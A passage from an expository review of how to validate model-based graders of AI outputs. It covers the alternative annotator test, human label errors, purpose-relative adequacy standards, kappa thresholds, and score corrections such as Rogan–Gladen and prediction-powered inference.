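Suppose Anna and the grader tie on 70 of 100 outputs, the grader does better on 12, and Anna does better on 18. Then ρ_f is 0.82 and ρ_h is 0.88, so the grader is slightly worse than Anna. With a margin of 0.2, ρ_f has to exceed 0.68, and it does so significantly (p is about 0.006). With a margin of 0.1, ρ_f has to exceed 0.78, and the difference between 0.82 and 0.78 could be due to chance (p is about 0.23).

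Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled markers such as trained students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money. This makes the test most lenient where the work is hardest, although mistakes there may also be more serious. They allow evaluators to set a different margin for that reason. The margin can determine whether a grader passes. Across ten datasets, the four graders they compared nearly always passed with any margin above 0.3 and nearly always failed with any margin below 0.05. A report that a grader passed is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the margin.

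The test proposed by Calderon and colleagues measures how closely a grader agrees with the group, which is the same as accuracy only if the group is right. They prove that, for categorical labels, the ideal grader under this test always gives the majority verdict. A grader would therefore score lower for contradicting the majority, even when the majority was wrong and the grader was right.

A weak grader can also pass because most of the human labels are the same. On SummEval, the benchmark of summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral-v3 also gave mostly top scores and was the only grader to pass on that criterion, although its scores over the whole benchmark had a correlation of just 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

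### German law exams

In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) applied the test in law, where experts differ widely. They describe an earlier study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams on Germany's scale of 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for an exam differed by 6.47 points on average, and only 42% of marks fell within one point of the exam's average.

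*BenGER* gives AI systems written cases in German law to solve, and its main grader, GPT-5.4-mini, marks the solutions out of 100 against a rubric of ten criteria. To check the grader, the researchers took 15 cases with three solutions each: one by a person, one by a person using AI, and one by a model. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each solution without knowing who or what had written it. The person who wrote the case, and so knew the intended solution, also marked it.

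The highest and lowest of the three blind marks differed by 23.9 points out of 100 on average. GPT-5.4-mini's mark was typically 10.8 points from the reviewers' mean, but its errors above and below that mean cancelled out, so the average difference was −0.01 points. The model's kappa with the reviewers was 0.60 on whether a solution passed or failed.

Nagl and colleagues ran the alternative annotator test on six graders with a margin of 0.15. On solutions written by people, with or without AI help, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each won against three of the five reviewers and so passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each won against two, and the other two graders each won against at most one.

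A variant of the test used the case author's mark as the only standard and counted how many of the five reviewers the grader matched or beat. GPT-5.4-mini beat three on the human-written solutions and none on the model-written ones. This variant used a margin of 0.20, which Nagl and colleagues call stricter, but a larger margin makes the test easier to pass.

The failure on model-written solutions matters most because the benchmark uses the grader to mark those. The grader's correlation with the blind reviewers was also lower on them, at 0.64 against 0.76. However, each reviewer marked only about nine model-written solutions. With so few, even a grader exactly as good as the reviewers would usually fail, so the failure could be due to too little data or to a worse grader.

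The passes are also uncertain. With five reviewers, the share of wins can change only in steps of 20 percentage points, and the 95% interval for GPT-5.4-mini's share runs from 15% to 95%. Nagl and colleagues therefore call the two passes a promising direction rather than an established result.

### How errors in human labels distort a grader's error rates

The effect of wrong labels on a grader's measured sensitivity and specificity depends on the base rate. Take 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. Suppose human markers have a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%:

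| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Truly correct** | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| **Truly incorrect** | 10 | 90 | 100 |

People label 135 answers incorrect, but a third of those are correct. A perfect grader would pass those 45, so its measured specificity would be 90/135, or 67%.

Suppose a grader has the same true error rates as the people but makes its mistakes independently of theirs. Of the 135 answers that people label incorrect, it marks as incorrect 81 of the 90 that really are and about 2 of the other 45. Its measured specificity is about 62%, although its true specificity is 90%. Its measured sensitivity hardly changes, at 94% instead of 95%. The measured rate falls more for the rarer class because people mislabel a small share of the many correct answers, and these make up a large part of the small group labeled incorrect.

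Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to undo this when the human error rates are known. Let s_H be the people's sensitivity and α_H the share of incorrect answers that they wrongly pass. The share of answers that people label correct is:

r = s_H θ + α_H (1 − θ)

where θ is the true score. Solving for the true score gives:

θ = (r − α_H) / (s_H − α_H)

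In the example, r is 0.865, so θ is (0.865 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.90, as it should be.

The grader's own rates follow in the same way. Let p be the share of all answers that the grader passes, and a the share that both the grader and the people pass. The share that are truly correct and that the grader passes is then:

x = (a − α_H p) / (s_H − α_H)

Here p is 0.865 and a is about 0.813, so x is 0.855. Dividing x by the true score gives a sensitivity of 0.855 / 0.90 = 95%. The grader's other passes, p − x = 0.01, went to incorrect answers. It passed a tenth of the incorrect answers, so its specificity is 90%.

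The correction for the grader assumes that, among answers with the same true verdict, the grader's mistakes are independent of the people's. This often fails, because a persuasive wrong answer can fool both. In the extreme case, the grader makes exactly the same 55 mistakes as the people, so it agrees with every label. Its measured sensitivity and specificity are then both 100%, although its true rates are still 95% and 90%. The correction gives a sensitivity of 102%, which reveals the problem because it is impossible. If only some of the mistakes were shared, the correction would give a plausible but wrong figure.

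The evaluator must also know the human labelers' error rates, which requires a set of answers whose true verdicts are known, for instance from careful adjudication. Any uncertainty in those rates carries over into the corrected score, and collecting more ordinary labels doesn't remove it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues note that without such a set, one fallible label per answer is generally not enough to determine the true score.

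### When systems outperform their markers

Errors in the reference labels matter more as systems improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent failures. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks. On the three that draw on published exercises, they attributed only four of 152 apparent failures to the model, and the rest to flawed questions, wrong reference answers or graders that did not recognise a correct answer in another form.

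The clearest case is CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. The physicists corrected the question or reference answer for 29 of its 50 problems and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score then rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same model-based grader. The grader could not have produced the higher score by comparing answers with the original key more accurately.

Some of the other increases are harder to interpret. On four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had originally been marked wrong, so they could find correct answers that had been marked wrong, but not wrong answers that had been marked correct. They also dropped flawed questions, which raises a score by itself. The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam shrank from 202 questions to 116, while GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing 86 questions that a system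 always failed would alone have raised a score of 47.3% to about 82%.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each supplied by an expert with a solution. The researchers rejected a model-based grader as an unnecessary source of error and rewrote the questions so that nearly every answer was a number. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right. After the final runs, the researchers analysed the answers automatically and found two questions that did not fully specify a convention, so more than one answer could be right. Their answer key accepts the conventions the agents chose, and they warn that other ambiguities may remain.

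When a system makes few mistakes, errors in the answer key can outnumber them. If a system fails one of 50 questions and the key is wrong on two others, the system will score 94% instead of 98%, and two of its three apparent failures will be correct answers. A grader that marked those two answers correct would agree with the key less often than one that repeated the key's mistakes.

An expert's first answer is then no longer a good enough standard, but people may still be able to check an answer they would have struggled to find. Chandra and colleagues asked contributors for problems whose solutions were hard to guess but simple to verify. In such fields, the evaluator can have an expert or an independent calculation settle each mismatch between the system's answer and the key. Reviewing only these failures can only raise the score, whereas the same check on a random sample of the passes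 would also find answers that match a wrong key.

Human judgment works as the standard where checking an answer is easier than producing one. No calculation can settle which of three marks for a legal opinion is right, so Nagl and colleagues treat the standard in law as a range of plausible expert marks.

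## Whether a grader need only be reliable for its domain and purpose

An evaluator could hold every grader to the same minimum accuracy, or let the minimum depend on what the marks are for. The case for letting it depend on the purpose runs as follows:

1. A grader is an instrument, and its verdicts matter because someone draws a conclusion from them.
2. Different errors spoil different conclusions.
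3. A grader's error rates vary from one domain to another.
4. A grader therefore needs to be accurate only in the domain that the conclusion covers, and only in the respects on which the conclusion depends.

Few people would dispute that a grader is an instrument, and there is good evidence for the empirical claims about errors and domains. The conclusion is about how accurate a grader has to be, not how an evaluator would know, since a grader can be good enough for a purpose even when the evaluator has no evidence that it is.

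### Validity and adequacy for purpose

The idea is older than model-based graders. In educational testing, the psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity belongs to the interpretations and uses of a test's scores rather than to the test itself. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's guidelines, take the same position. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026) applies this view to model-based graders. On this view, a claim that a grader is valid is incomplete unless it specifies what someone wants to conclude from the grader's marks.

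Michael Kane, another testing theorist, turned the idea into a procedure known as argument-based validity. The evaluator writes down each inference that leads from the score to the decision and looks for evidence for each one. Suppose a bank wants to let a chatbot answer customers' questions because a grader passed 90% of its answers on a test. The bank is making four inferences:

- **Scoring:** the grader's verdicts show which answers are correct.
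- **Generalisation:** the chatbot would do about as well on other questions of the same kind.
- **Extrapolation:** it would also do about as well on the questions that customers really ask.
- **Decision:** a 90% success rate is high enough, given what a wrong answer costs.

How much the grader's errors matter depends on the decision the score is used for. Suppose the chatbot's true score is 85% and the grader reports 90%. If the bank requires 70%, the error does no harm. If the bank requires 88%, the error leads it to approve a chatbot it should have rejected. Even with a perfect grader, the score would be a poor guide to how the chatbot handles customers if they asked much harder questions than those on the test.

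Philosophers of science have reached a similar position about scientific models. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a purpose rather than whether it is true, because they usually know that some of its assumptions are false. Parker distinguishes two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a particular instance if using it achieves the purpose on that occasion, which can happen by luck. It is adequate for a type of use if it is very likely to achieve the purpose whenever people use it in that way. An evaluator who wants to rely on a grader needs the second kind. A raw score that is right on one test because the errors happened to cancel is weak evidence of it.

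Parker also argues that adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances, as well as on the model and the thing it represents. For example, a computer model that amplifies errors in its input data may fail at a prediction it would get right if scientists estimated those data differently. Similarly, the grader that scored a system 9.9 points too low on fire-safety answers is inadequate for an evaluator who reports the raw score, but may be adequate for one who corrects the score using human labels.

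Tying the standard to the purpose can raise it as well as lower it. Parker notes that the required probability of success can depend on how important the purpose is, and that a model should be checked more carefully when wrongly accepting it would have serious consequences.

### Different errors spoil different conclusions

Zhao and Li's results show how the best grader can change with the purpose. They had three models mark 996 students' short answers to science questions on a scale from 0 to 4. Each model marked every answer three times, with very similar results. An answer counted as correct if its average mark was at least 3. The official labels served as the reference, and the published rates imply that about 250 answers were correct and that the graders made roughly these errors:

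| Grader | Kappa | Correct answers rejected | Incorrect answers accepted | Raw score (true score 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.59 | 77 | 77 | 25% |
| DeepSeek | 0.58 | 73 | 86 | 26% |
| Qianwen | 0.49 | 125 | 44 | 17% |

GPT is the best choice for estimating what share of the answers is correct, because it wrongly accepts about as many answers as it wrongly rejects. Qianwen would underestimate that share by eight percentage points. But Qianwen accepted far fewer incorrect answers, so it would suit a teacher who mainly wants to avoid telling students that a wrong answer is right, even though GPT has the higher kappa.

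The cut-off mark explains part of this difference. Given one correct and one incorrect answer chosen at random, GPT gives the correct one the higher mark about 91% of the time, and Qianwen about 87%. With a stricter cut-off, GPT might therefore have beaten Qianwen at avoiding wrong passes too. The purpose would then determine how to set up the grader rather than which model to use.

A grader can also get the average mark right and the ranking wrong, or the reverse. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. If a grader awards the same five marks in reverse order, the average is still correct even though the ranking is backwards.

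Their experiments came close to both extremes. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and textbooks. When the models had the correct solution, the average of their marks differed from the human mark by 8.3% of the available marks. When the researchers supplied a deliberately wrong solution, the error rose to 31.6%, because the models marked correct answers down for not matching it. The marks still preserved most of the human ranking, and their rank correlation with the human marks fell only from 0.885 to 0.772.

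The opposite happened on essays, where showing the models examples that people had already marked cut their average error from 13.4 marks out of 100 to 3.2, but the rank correlation with the human marks was still only 0.03. The examples apparently taught the models where marks usually fall without helping them recognise a better essay. A department could perhaps use such marks to estimate a class average, but only if the class is much like the one that supplied the examples. It could not use them to rank its students.

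### How accuracy varies between domains

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human judgments on 20 datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.84 on a test of instruction following to −0.24, which is below chance, on the safety of conversations. Subject matter explains only part of this variation, because kappa on instruction following fell to 0.58 when the test used answers designed to mislead the grader. All the models also agreed with people more about human-written text than about text from other models, which is what graders usually mark.

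These figures exaggerate how much the accuracy of graders varies. On the safety dataset with the lowest kappa, individual people agreed with the pooled human verdict at a kappa of only 0.27, so the standard was weak. When a model refused to give a judgment, the researchers substituted a random one, which pulls kappa towards zero. The models are also old. But disagreement among people cannot explain every low figure. On one set of chatbot conversations, individual people agreed with the pooled verdict at a kappa of 0.58, while GPT-4o agreed with it at only 0.05.

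Yeadon and colleagues found that newer models' agreement with human markers varied widely between types of work within a single subject. On university exam questions, the models' rank correlations with human marks ranged from 0.61 to 0.70 when they had no solution to mark from. On scientific plots, three models reached 0.84 to 0.91. On essays, with no marking guidance, no model exceeded 0.15.

The essay result reflects the human markers' inconsistency as much as the models' ability. Five people marked each set of essays, and the rank correlation between any two of them averaged 0.05. Even a grader that measured the true quality of every essay perfectly would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the five people's average. The high correlations for plots may also overstate the models' ability, because the test mixed students' work, which people gave an average of 64 marks out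 of 70, with AI-generated work that averaged 41. A grader could achieve a high correlation largely by telling these two groups apart. The study is good evidence that a successful check on one format does not carry over to another, but weaker evidence of how much worse the models are at marking essays.

Error rates can differ just as much within a domain. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, had finance professionals write 160 questions and judge six models' answers to them. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Several of the models then acted as graders, choosing between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. GPT-4o's kappa with the human verdicts depended on whether it could answer the question itself:

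| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions it could answer | Questions it could not answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Its own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o answered 68% of the finance questions correctly, so a single kappa for "finance" would average two very different values, one for the questions it answered correctly and one for the rest. Current models can answer more of these questions, but an evaluator who tests the strongest systems will often use questions that the grader cannot answer either. Giving the grader a correct reference answer removes most of the difference, but someone has to check that the answer is correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning.

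### One threshold for every use

The rival view is that a grader must reach a certain level of accuracy whatever its marks are used for. Weil (1983), in *What is an Adequate Model?*, described the same disagreement about simulation models. He traced the absolute standard to classical statistics, in which a model is invalid if its correlation with past data falls below a threshold, regardless of its use. His alternative was decision theory, which is concerned with the value of information.

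People who evaluate graders borrow thresholds from several places. The best known are the bands for kappa that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. They labeled values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect, and acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

Automated essay scoring has stricter rules, which come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. As Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise them, common practice requires that:

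- the correlation between automated and human scores, or their quadratic weighted kappa (a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones), is at least 0.70
- agreement between the automated system and a person is less than 0.10 below the agreement between two people
- the average automated score differs from the average human score by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

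The reasoning behind 0.70 is that its square is about one half, so the automated scores account for roughly half the variation in the human scores. That isn't directly related to how serious a mistake would be.

Under the 0.70 rule alone, the fire-safety grader (kappa 0.74) would pass and the grader of bibliography entries (kappa about 0.67) would fail, although the fire-safety grader distorted its results far more.

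The fire-safety grader does fail the rule about averages. With a true score of 72%, the standard deviation of the pass-or-fail marks is √(0.72 × 0.28), or 0.449, so an error of 0.099 is 0.22 standard deviations. But the rule would allow an error of up to 6.7 points, which is too large for anyone who needs to know whether the system scores above 70%.

In search engine research, evaluators label which documents are relevant to a query and rank search systems by how well they find those documents. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, suggest that when a model replaces the human labellers, the new ranking should match the old one with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.9. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Without ties, a tau of 0.9 means that the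 two rankings order 5% of pairs differently.

The figure comes from an experiment in which two sets of human labels for the same documents produced rankings with a tau of 0.8956. The kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.52. Model-based graders show the same pattern. Arabzadeh and Clarke cite one whose kappa with human labels was between 0.4 and 0.5, but whose rankings had taus between 0.87 and 0.94. An evaluator who insisted on a "substantial" kappa would have rejected both that grader and the second set of human labels, although either would have served well for ranking. (Rankings have problems of their own, especially when a grader makes more errors on some systems than on others.)

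These numbers were meant for particular uses, and people treat them as universal thresholds mostly when they reuse them without the original context. The tau of 0.9 concerns rankings of search systems. Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests. The first kind of evidence they list is how well the scoring system's capabilities fit the purpose of the assessment. Rotou and Rupp (2020), in *Evaluations of Automated Scoring Systems in Practice*, also include the purpose, the design of the test and the quality of the human scores in their evaluation.

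Casabianca and colleagues ask how guidelines for an accuracy measure should vary with the length and stakes of a test. They degraded the automated marks for one question in an English test and examined the effect on students' final scores. The question was worth two of the test's 43 points, so even very poor marking could change a student's total by at most two points, whereas in a three-question test the same marking could determine who passes.

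Fixed thresholds still have practical advantages. An organisation can adopt one before it sees any results, apply it easily to hundreds of test questions and explain it to outsiders. Texas does something like this for its state reading and writing tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* (2024) reports that every automatically scored question met the same performance criteria on a random sample of answers. The scoring system nevertheless did poorly on the answers for which it reported low confidence, and the agency sends those to human markers. The criteria set a minimum standard for scoring a question automatically, and the human marking protects individual students.

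### Scores that other people reuse

One objection to a purpose-relative standard is that the people who check a grader are often not the people who use its marks. The groundedness marks in *Unjamming Deferrals*, for example, were accurate enough for an average but often wrong about individual answers. A published average doesn't show how often individual marks are wrong, so a developer might use them to decide which answers to rewrite and often choose the wrong ones.

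The same dispute exists about scientific data. In *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose*, Bokulich and Parker (2021) argue that scientists should judge data by their adequacy for particular purposes. In *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, Wallis (2026) replies that this can stop being a good way to evaluate data when different people generate and use them, and gives an example from microbiome research.

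Defenders of the purpose-relative view can answer that a grader put to a new use needs a new check, which the new user can carry out. Climate science shows this is possible. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), scientists gave some climate models less weight, or excluded them, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other variables. They had the expertise and data to test each model for each use, but someone reading a leaderboard may have only a percentage score.

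The answer therefore works only if the original evaluator publishes enough for others to repeat the check, including the grader's verdicts, the labelled sample and the table of errors. Evaluators can also foresee many uses. Anyone who publishes scores for 20 models should expect readers to rank them, and should check whether the grader is reliable enough for that, even if they only wanted the individual scores. The objection gives evaluators more purposes to consider, but it does not support a single threshold, because a minimum kappa of 0.70 would not have protected readers of the fire-safety score.

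### Which domain a verdict belongs to

Calling a grader "reliable for its domain" assumes that each verdict has only one domain. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman raised a similar objection, known as the generality problem, against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Suppose someone looks through a window and believes there is a maple tree outside. We could describe the process as seeing, as recognising a tree in daylight, or as recognising a maple through glass. Each description covers a different set of cases and has a different success rate, and reliabilism does not specify which rate determines whether the belief is justified.

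The same problem arises with graders. One question in the study by Krumdick and colleagues is how a two-year lease on some telephones affects a company's accounts. A grader's verdict on an answer counts as a verdict about finance, about a calculation, and perhaps about a question the grader cannot answer itself, and the grader's error rate is different for each of these classes.

For conclusions about a whole set of answers, the evaluation's purpose determines the relevant domain. If an evaluator wants a system's score on a particular test, the domain is that system's answers to that test, whatever mixture of types they contain. The evaluator can estimate the grader's error rates from a random sample of those answers, but the rates may not hold for a test with a different mixture. Suppose a grader is right 90% of the time on questions it can answer and 60% of the time on the rest. If it can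 answer 68% of a test's questions, its overall accuracy is 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.32 × 0.6, or 80%. On a harder test where it can answer only 40%, its overall accuracy falls to 72%, even though its accuracy on each type of question is unchanged.

An evaluator who expects the mixture of answer types to change can measure the grader's accuracy on each type separately and recombine the results, but this leaves few labels for each type. If a grader is right on 360 of 400 labelled answers, its accuracy is probably between 87% and 93%. If the evaluator divides those answers into 20 types and the grader is right on 18 of the 20 answers of one type, its accuracy on that type could be between about 70% and 97%. Parker makes the related point that a scientific model can count as adequate by coincidence if its context of use is so narrow that it covers only a few possible cases.

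The generality problem remains when someone has to decide whether to trust a grader's verdict on a single answer. That purpose does not determine which population to sample, and reasonable choices of domain can give different error rates for the same verdict.

### Evaluators who set themselves a low standard

If the standard depends on the purpose, evaluators can choose a purpose whose standard their grader already meets. They can also choose a measure that makes the grader look good. The models that had seen marked example essays differed from the average human mark by only 3.2 marks, whereas two human markers differed from each other by 6.8 on average. An evaluator who published only those two numbers could make the models look better than people, although the models could hardly rank the essays. Evaluators can similarly choose a margin that makes the alternative annotator test easier to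 pass.

A fixed threshold protects against this less than it seems to, because kappa depends on the share of correct answers in the test set. An evaluator could reach the required value by choosing a balanced set.

A better protection is for the evaluator to write down the intended conclusion, the largest tolerable error and the measure before seeing any results. Readers can then judge whether that error is small enough to support the conclusion. This is harder to evade than a general threshold, because an evaluator who wants to claim that a system is safe has to justify tolerating, for example, a ten-point error.

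When scientists cannot establish that a climate model predicts future warming within a given margin, Parker suggests asking whether it is adequate for an easier purpose, such as showing which outcomes are possible. Similarly, if a grader is too inaccurate to measure how often a system fails, an evaluator can still use it to find examples for people to review. The conclusion must then be more modest too. The evaluator can report the failures that people confirmed, but not a failure rate based on the grader's marks.

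### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidelines for automated tests of language models and AI agents. The first of its three parts covers defining an evaluation's objectives and choosing benchmarks to match, and the others cover running the tests and reporting the results. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and states that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. NIST also asked for comments on when other kinds of evaluation would be more useful.

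The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built its 2026 guidance partly on this draft. The Network tells evaluators to specify an evaluation's purpose before they develop or run a test, because the purpose "shapes every decision that follows", including the choice of measure. A company that screens job applicants might want high sensitivity to avoid missing strong candidates, or high precision to filter out weak ones. Average accuracy suits a question about typical performance, and worst-case statistics suit an assessment of risk.

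The network also says evaluators should decide deliberately whether to automate the grading, since automation can push them towards measuring whatever a machine can easily score. Besides checking a model-based grader against human labels, they should test it for bias and calibration and keep both its logs and those of the system under test. The network recommends considering several graders or rubrics and regards registering the objectives and methods in advance as best practice.

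The network's advice on graders sets no minimum for agreement, kappa or the size of the human-labelled sample. This fits the view that requirements depend on purpose, but it gives little help to an evaluator deciding whether a measured kappa of 0.6 is enough. The guidance also deals mainly with tests of what models can do. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, where a few missed failures can matter more than a small error in an average.

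## Estimating a score and correcting it with human labels

Evaluators often use a grader to estimate a system's true score. A grader that makes many mistakes can still serve this purpose, because an evaluator who knows its error rates can correct the raw score. But measuring those rates takes human labels, which the evaluator could also use to estimate the score directly, so the grader is worth using only if it improves on the estimate from the labels alone.

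### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A grader passes correct answers at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and incorrect answers at a rate of 1 − specificity. If the true score is θ, then:

raw score = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives:

raw score = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 as their main example. Its raw score is 0.6θ + 0.3:

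| True score | Raw score | Error in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | +30 |
| 25% | 45% | +20 |
| 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 100% | 90% | −10 |

If the true score is below 75%, the grader wrongly passes more answers than it wrongly fails, so the raw score is too high. Above 75%, there are more correct answers to fail by mistake and fewer incorrect ones to pass, so the raw score is too low. At exactly 75%, wrong passes and wrong failures each make up 7.5% of all answers and cancel out. The grader also shrinks differences between scores, so if a developer improves the system from 50% to 60%, the raw score rises by only six points.

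Solving the equation for the true score gives the correction:

θ = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A raw score of 60% therefore becomes (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 50%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The same formula corrects for known errors in human labels, with the people's error rates in place of the grader's.

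The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often, in which case no correction is possible. Dividing by J magnifies any error in the raw score or in the estimated error rates. A one-point error in the raw score becomes 1.7 points when J is 0.6 and ten points when J is 0.1. In Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two graders had J values of 0.09 and 0.18 on biology answers by the model Gemma 3 12B, and the intervals for the corrected score covered most of the range from 0 to 100%.

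The correction also works for scales with more than two grades, but the evaluator then needs the probability that the grader assigns each grade, for each true grade. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 items on a six-grade scale, with a grader that avoided the extremes. It put about 312 items in "weak accept" when 250 belonged there, and a correction based on 200 labels reduced the estimate to about 265. For "weak reject", where 300 items belonged, the correction changed the estimate from 322 to 280, which is hardly closer. Six grades involve 30 error rates, so 200 labels provide little information about each.

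### A confidence interval for the corrected score

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a labelled sample, so the corrected score is uncertain for two reasons: the test set is finite, and so is the labelled sample. Lee and colleagues calculate a confidence interval that includes both. The variance of the corrected score is approximately:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

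Here p is the raw score on n graded answers. The specificity q₀ comes from m₀ labelled answers that are incorrect, and the sensitivity q₁ from m₁ that are correct. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the estimate. In small samples this interval would be too narrow, so the method adds two imaginary verdicts, one right and one wrong, to the counts used to estimate each of q₀ and q₁. It also makes a similar adjustment to the raw score and shifts the interval's centre slightly.

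Grading more answers shrinks only the p(1 − p)/n term. For the grader in the table, with a true score of 50%, 1,000 graded answers and 200 labels split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, the interval is about 21 points wide. Grading a million more answers would narrow it only to about 18 points, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the labels.

Lee and colleagues simulated this grader with 1,000 test answers and 200 labels. They tried 21 true scores between 0 and 100% and repeated each case 10,000 times. The corrected interval contained the true score about 95% of the time for every true score. An interval calculated as if the grader's marks were correct almost never contained it, except at a few values.

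Evaluators can also use the formula to plan how many labels to collect. For a raw score of 30%, Lee and colleagues estimate that an interval narrower than 0.1 (ten percentage points) requires about 200 labels. They may mean 200 of each type, because their formula gives a width of about 0.13 for 200 labels in total and a width below 0.1 only from about 360. The example is also favourable, because a raw score of 30% with this grader implies a true score of zero, and the method discards the part of the interval below zero, which is about half of it. At a true score of 50%, an interval of the same width requires about 650 labels.

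An evaluator can somewhat reduce the number of human labels needed by labelling more of whichever type of answer, correct or incorrect, contributes more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues suggest finding the best split from a pilot of ten correct and ten incorrect answers. This works only if the evaluator already has a supply of answers known to be correct and another known to be incorrect, and normally nobody knows which answers are correct until people have labelled them.

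They also tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The score was a model's win rate, and the users' votes were the reference labels. GPT-4.1-mini graded comparisons involving six older models, and the researchers used a random 10% of the votes to estimate the grader's error rates. Over 100 random splits, the correction brought the average error in the win rate closer to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

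### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). The evaluator averages the grader's marks on the unlabelled answers, then adds the mean gap between human and grader marks on the labelled sample:

estimate = grader's average on unlabelled answers + mean of (human mark − grader's mark) on labelled answers

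Suppose a grader passes 60% of 5,000 answers. On a separate random sample of 200 answers from the same test, the grader passes 62% and people pass 53%. The grader's pass rate on the sample is 9 points too high, so we subtract 9 points from 60% and estimate 51%. If the grader is too lenient, we expect its leniency to raise both of its pass rates by the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. The estimate is therefore unbiased however bad the grader is. The method also works for numerical scores.

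A bad grader can still make the estimate less precise than the labels alone, because the gap between human and grader marks may vary more than the human marks do. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the grader's influence in that case:

estimate = mean human mark + λ × (grader's average on unlabelled answers − its average on labelled answers)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the grader. With unlimited graded answers, the best λ is the covariance of the human and grader marks divided by the variance of the grader's marks. For the grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the best λ at a true score of 50% is 0.15 / 0.24, or about 0.63.

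Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods for yes-or-no marks when people label a random sample of the answers under test. They prove that in large samples PPI always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance possible. Their formulas give these widths for a 95% interval from 200 labels, with a true score of 50% and unlimited graded answers:

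| Method | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 13.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 17.9 points | 10.4 points |
| PPI | 12.1 points | 8.8 points |
| PPI++ | 11.0 points | 8.3 points |

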